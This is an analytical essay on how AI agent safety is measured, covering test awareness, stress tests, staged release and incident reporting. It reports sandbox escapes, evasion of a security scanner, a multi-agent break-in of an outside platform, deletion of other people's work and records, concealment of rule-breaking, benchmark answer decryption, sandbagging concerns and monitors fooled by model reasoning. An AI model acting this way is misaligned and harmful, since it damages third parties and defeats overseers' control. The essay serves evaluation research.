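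These percentages don't measure how much awareness changed the model's behaviour. A choice shaped by awareness could be a refusal, a remark to the tester or a decision to go ahead because nothing seems real. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The effect could be large. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, and awareness shaped a choice in 43%. If awareness prevented misbehaviour in one in 20 of those, the rate without it would be about 3.2%.

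The same uncertainty affects one of Mythos 5.2's best results. The model faced more than 1,800 scenarios, most of them solvable only by breaking out of a deliberately weakened sandbox. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox 3.1% of the time, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Better training could explain all of that drop, or the newer model may have recognised more of the scenarios as tests.

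Different measures of test awareness can also rank models differently. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that the model voiced awareness more often than its recent predecessors, while data from Anthropic's Petri tool suggested the opposite. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Recognising a capability test can raise or lower a model's score. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the company's concern that a model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. The opposite happened on BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers.

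### More steps, more clues

A chat message gives a model little to go on. An agent on a two-day job may make hundreds of tool calls, and any result could contain something odd, such as a company chat in which nobody has ever made a typing error. If 1% of results contain a giveaway, independently of each other, the chance that an agent has met at least one after n calls is

1 − 0.99^n

or about 10% after 10 calls, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. Real systems are odd too, so one clue may not be enough. And length can hardly make conventional suites more recognisable, because GPT-5.2 could already identify nearly all of their runs. The problem is greatest for tests that start out looking real.

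An agent that begins to suspect partway through a run that it is being tested would also distort the evidence about when failures happen. If it becomes more careful from the sixth hour, harmful actions will seem to get rarer late in the run, whether or not they do in real use.

Neither Williams and colleagues nor Apollo reports awareness by length of run, and the indirect evidence is hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in 0.007% of replayed chats, while GPT-6 Astra mentioned a test in 9.6% of simulated coding runs, but the models and the measures both differ. GPT-5.2 also metagamed far more on coding suites than on question-answering ones. Coding tasks take more steps, but they also tend to have hidden tests, which give any programmer a reason to think about the grader.

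Evaluators could measure the effect of length on suspicion by cutting real and simulated trajectories off after 10, 50 and 200 steps and asking a fresh copy of the model to classify each piece as real or simulated. If suspicion rises with length only in the simulated runs, the environment contains cues that reveal the test, and engineers can look for the step where they appear. To see whether suspicion also changes behaviour, evaluators could tell the agent at a random point in half of the runs that it is in a test, then compare its later actions with those in the other half.

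Realism gets harder to maintain as runs get longer, because every file, account and reply has to stay consistent with everything the agent has already seen or changed. Business Standard reports that Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. Connecting an agent to live systems would take less work and be fully realistic, but its mistakes would affect those systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude was connected to live systems by accident. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

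## Stress tests, incidents and staged release

Random samples of ordinary work rarely contain the situations in which an agent behaves worst, so designers of stress tests choose scenarios that are likely to make it fail. For example, a refund agent might deal with a thief who has a stolen order number and an urgent story, or a coding agent might get a task it can finish only by breaking a rule.

### What a provoked failure can establish

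Suppose the refund agent pays the thief in 60 of 200 runs. The developer now knows that the failure exists. The trajectories also show how bad it can get, since an agent that refunds one lamp does less damage than one that goes on to refund everything else in the account. A forecast needs one more number:

failure rate in use = share of runs in which the scenario occurs × failure rate in the scenario

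If there are several scenarios, the developer adds up the products. With 200 runs, the 30% is accurate to within about six percentage points, but the test gives no information about how often such a thief turns up:

| How often the scenario occurs | Failures per week in 2 million runs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 runs | 600 |
| 1 in 100,000 runs | 6 |
| 1 in 10 million runs | 0.06 |

The best reason to run stress tests is that severe failures are often too rare to show up in ordinary runs. If the thief appears in one run in a million and the agent fails in 30% of those runs, it fails in 3 runs out of 10 million. A developer would need about 10 million ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, but only nine runs of the scenario. The scenario's current frequency may not matter much, because if thieves discover that the story works, they will tell it more often, and it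 could become common within weeks.

Designers often adjust a scenario until something goes wrong, and small adjustments can change the result greatly, so the 30% should not be read as a forecast. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly, a thirtyfold difference. Predicting a rate in real use from either figure would require knowing how users word their instructions.

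Stress tests might still show whether a new model is better than the last one, but their record so far is poor. In the replay study, OpenAI's challenging prompts predicted the direction of only 7 of 13 large changes.

### Seven comparisons of the same two models

The Astra card shows how much the answer depends on the scenario. It compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several ways:

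| Failure | Sol | Astra | Sol's rate divided by Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifies data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% | About 210 |
| Attacks a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% | – |
| Tries to get round a blocked command | 5% | 0% | – |
| Works around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% | 3.4 |
| Causes unintended harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 |
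| The same, with rules on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 |
| Severity 3 action in replayed coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% | 2.1 |

Astra failed less often in all seven scenarios. The improvement was smallest in the replayed coding work, which is the closest to real use, where failures fell by half. At the other extreme, the failure disappeared completely. The overall change in the failure rate in real use is an average across scenarios, weighted by how often each one causes failures, so a large improvement in one unusual scenario may barely affect it.

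OpenAI built the test with the planted target after its agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July. The target was part of the surrounding test system, and the assigned hacking problems were hard enough to give the agent an incentive to attack it. OpenAI says it did not create training tasks specifically for this test, although Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere. It also warns that recording no attacks in this test doesn't establish that Astra respects every boundary in real work.

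Agreement about the direction is less convincing because Astra often suspected it was being tested. Apollo Research, which ran the data-falsification task, found that Astra voiced this suspicion in 41.1% of its samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its short evaluation were not substantial evidence either way.

### OpenAI's long-running model

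On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published details of the failures its existing tests had missed in its long-running internal model. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to publish them. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the environment meant to keep it off the outside network, and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had run into the same barrier and given up.

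That detail helps explain why the old tests were uninformative. A model passes if it stops at the barrier, whether it stops because it respects the rule or because it lacks the persistence to break it. Training a model to persist removes the second reason, and a test suite that worked well on earlier models can miss that change.

In another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its next one and told the user why.

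OpenAI paused access and wrote adversarial tests based on the incidents. It trained the model further, partly because models were getting worse at remembering their instructions as runs got longer. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has looked at it, and gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions.

OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. One missed action was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine. This action would seem less severe if rated by its outcome than by what the model attempted.

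OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It does not say how many runs took place in that time. If staff had started 2,000 runs a week for four weeks, the upper limit under the 3/n rule would be about 1 serious circumvention in 2,700 runs.

### Did the new tests make the model safer?

OpenAI also makes the stronger claim that improving on the incident-based tests "in turn led to safer behavior once deployed in production". If so, scores on these tests predict at least the direction of change in real use, which most stress tests have not done. This is plausible because tests based on real trajectories can reproduce the length, tools and obstacles of real work.

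However, OpenAI doesn't report the model's scores on the new tests before and after the extra training, its failure rates in use for the two periods, or the number of runs behind those rates. Without these figures, an outsider can't tell whether a large gain on the tests went with a large gain in use or a barely detectable one.

The model, the monitor and the users' tools also changed at about the same time. A monitor that pauses risky sessions will reduce harm even if the model attempts as many forbidden actions as before. OpenAI could separate the model's effect from the monitor's by counting attempts per 100,000 runs, including attempts the monitor stopped, and using the same monitor to count attempts in the older trajectories.

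Judging incident-based tests by the incidents that inspired them also gives the tests an unfair advantage. A fairer check would be to build tests from the first month's incidents, use them to forecast which failures will become less common, and count failures in the second month. This would also show whether the tests help with new kinds of failure or only with repeats of old ones.

### Fewer failures, worse consequences

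According to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic held back an early version of the model from its internal coding agents for 24 hours of alignment testing. Staff ran about a dozen kinds of check in parallel, including an expanded automated audit and a replay of a week's real coding prompts. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model became available for internal use on 24 February 2026.

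Anthropic later saw "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal use. Nearly all, including the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model it released in April. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped every similar job on the server, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. Another version posted internal code on a public page against the user's wishes. In a few cases, the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

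The test results look reassuring beside these incidents. In simulated scenarios designed to tempt a model into destructive actions, the final version acted destructively in 0.3% of cases and gave up too easily in another 0.5%, the best results of any model tested. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The simulated and internal rates can't be used to check each other because they measure different behaviour in different units. A failure rate can't be calculated from the few dozen incidents either, because they are reported without the total number of runs.

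Anthropic reports that all versions of Mythos Preview were less risky than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, in every test that isolated the model's own choices. Yet Anthropic thought Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. It compares the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs.

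Expected harm can rise while the failure rate falls, because severity and exposure can rise at the same time. Suppose a new model fails half as often, but people give it twice as many jobs, and each failure does five times the damage because the model has more access. Expected harm is then five times as high, but a stress test that reports only the failure rate would show an improvement.

Anthropic later found several reasons why the 24-hour check had missed the worst behaviour. Its automated auditor had trouble simulating very long sessions. The behaviour was rare, so finding it required more transcripts. A small group of testers could not create as wide a variety of situations as a whole company would, and the one-day deadline encouraged them to look for blatant failures. The replayed prompts probably shared some of these limits, since people had written them for an older model that they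 trusted with less.

Later system cards include more tests of this kind, but few usable outcome figures. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 again reports unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but because both figures are upper limits, they don't show whether the rate went up or down. The card also says that an outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files elsewhere, which Anthropic rated as low severity. OpenAI's Astra card describes an initial period of restricted internal use, but the halving of severe failures that it highlights comes from simulation.

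### When the test does the damage

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being evaluated on a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

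The four cases in which Claude was accidentally connected to the internet and attacked real systems also came from hacking exercises. Anthropic reports that they involved seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed before the host removed it within an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

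Stress tests can be riskier than ordinary use. To measure what a model can do, evaluators often switch off safeguards that its customers would have and set tasks hard enough to encourage rule-breaking. In Anthropic's four incidents, the remaining protection was isolation from the internet, and the company believes that proper isolation would have prevented them all. It has added monitors that stop a test if a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

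Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The company then built tests with these features and others, using an automated auditor to play out each scenario:

| Model | Severe harm in a hacking exercise | Tries to leave its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
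| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

Mythos 5 does badly in both tests, which is consistent with its part in the most worrying incident. (Anthropic calls it the model most likely to leave its sandbox, but Anthropic's own figures put Sonnet 4.6 higher.) Otherwise, the two tests rank the models very differently. Mythos 5.1 has the third-worst score on the first test and the best on the second, and the rank correlation across all eight models is zero. A moderate correlation is still possible with so few models, but buyers have no reason to treat either column as a general safety ranking.

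In a third test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight models attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed grading attacked in 38% of runs. This shows that the test could detect a model that would attack, which makes the absence of attacks by the other eight more informative.

Anthropic cautions against treating the 82% as the rate in real use. The auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour, and the company doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions come up in deployment. In every harmful run of the hacking exercise, the model also identified some part of the situation as fake.

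The original incident suggests that the test is still relevant to real systems, because Mythos 5 had also repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. When researchers reran it from points in that trajectory with clearer signs that the internet was real, it behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model that too readily concludes that its surroundings are fake could therefore do real harm, even if it would never knowingly attack a real company.

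### The argument for staged release

Both companies conclude from these cases that testing has to continue after people start using a model. The argument for releasing a model in stages has three premises: no fixed test suite can cover everything an agent will meet, early use is limited and closely watched, and any harm at that stage is reversible. If all three hold, early use can reveal failures that tests miss while keeping harm to an acceptable level.

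Most people accept that test suites are incomplete, but some object that developers can use this as an excuse for weak tests. Impossible tasks and day-long sessions, for example, are easy to foresee. Anthropic replies that it is adding trajectories of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and groups of agents, but that the range of conditions is too large for any suite to catch every failure.

It is more doubtful whether developers watch early use closely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic failed to notice 141,006 test runs with unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted a review. Anthropic says only that it believed Claude could have obtained access in these runs. Three of the four incidents went unnoticed among them, and the company found the last one only in August, seven months after it happened.

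Monitoring may not be enough if the monitor relies on the model's own reasoning. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 trajectory, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer monitors, which look for attempts to leave a sandbox, caught the behaviour reliably, but the company built them after the incidents, when it knew what to look for.

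A model waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave would also look safe in early use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview acknowledges that a model could, in principle, avoid acting for many months for fear of getting caught. A clean record would then be poor evidence of alignment. Anthropic argues that earlier models lacked the ability to hide misaligned goals across so much use, and that it would expect to see clumsy attempts before any model became good at hiding them. It gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than usual.

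The incidents are the best evidence against the claim that early harm is reversible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the contest entry that its model had published, but other competitors had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. That leak did little damage, but a stolen database or a working attack tool would be just as hard to take back. OpenAI now encrypts copies of Astra-class models, restricts who can use them and monitors every session in which they use tools. Anthropic advised Mythos Preview's first outside users not to deploy it where reckless actions could cause harm that was hard to reverse. Developers have to arrange reversibility in advance through measures like these, because limiting the number of users does not limit what one agent can affect.

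The argument also rests on the unstated assumption that developers will fix the causes of the failures they find. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing its long-running model and publishing the details, but he thinks the company mostly treated the symptoms. He doubts that the model broke out of its sandbox because it had forgotten an instruction. He thinks the model still puts finishing the task above what the user wants, and the new monitor just catches it more often. If so, each round of fixes removes the failures that are easiest to see, and a more capable successor will fail in other ways.

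OpenAI says that it also improved the model's alignment. The later Astra results are some evidence that the effects of OpenAI's training now extend beyond the original incidents, because Astra improved on tests that OpenAI wrote after the training had finished. However, the improvement was much smaller in replayed work than in the test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, which is also what we would expect if Mowshowitz's objection were right.

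Staged release therefore works best for failures that are fairly common, easy to recognise and confined to systems the developer controls. A developer needs strong evidence of containment before testing or beginning to release an agent that can break into other people's computers. Test results can also stop a release altogether, as they did for GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What incident reports could add

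So far, developers have mostly chosen which incidents to describe and which figures to leave out, but new laws could change that. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

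The public will see little of California's incident reporting. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests and has the state's emergency services office publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. The law also defines critical incidents narrowly, covering catastrophic harm, some cases of death or injury, and models that deceive their developers to escape control in ways that materially raise catastrophic risk. An agent that shuts down colleagues' computing jobs would not normally qualify.

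Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate, because SB 53 doesn't require companies to report the number of runs. A company that reports ten incidents may have a safer agent than one that reports two, if people use its agent twenty times as much. Anonymised totals would also prevent anyone from matching an incident to the test scores of the model that caused it.

Developers could publish better data without waiting for a law. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, inside and outside the company, so it can count sessions as well as failures. If it published the rate of severity 3 actions in its own staff's coding work, using the same monitor and definition of severity, readers could see how accurate its replay forecast was.
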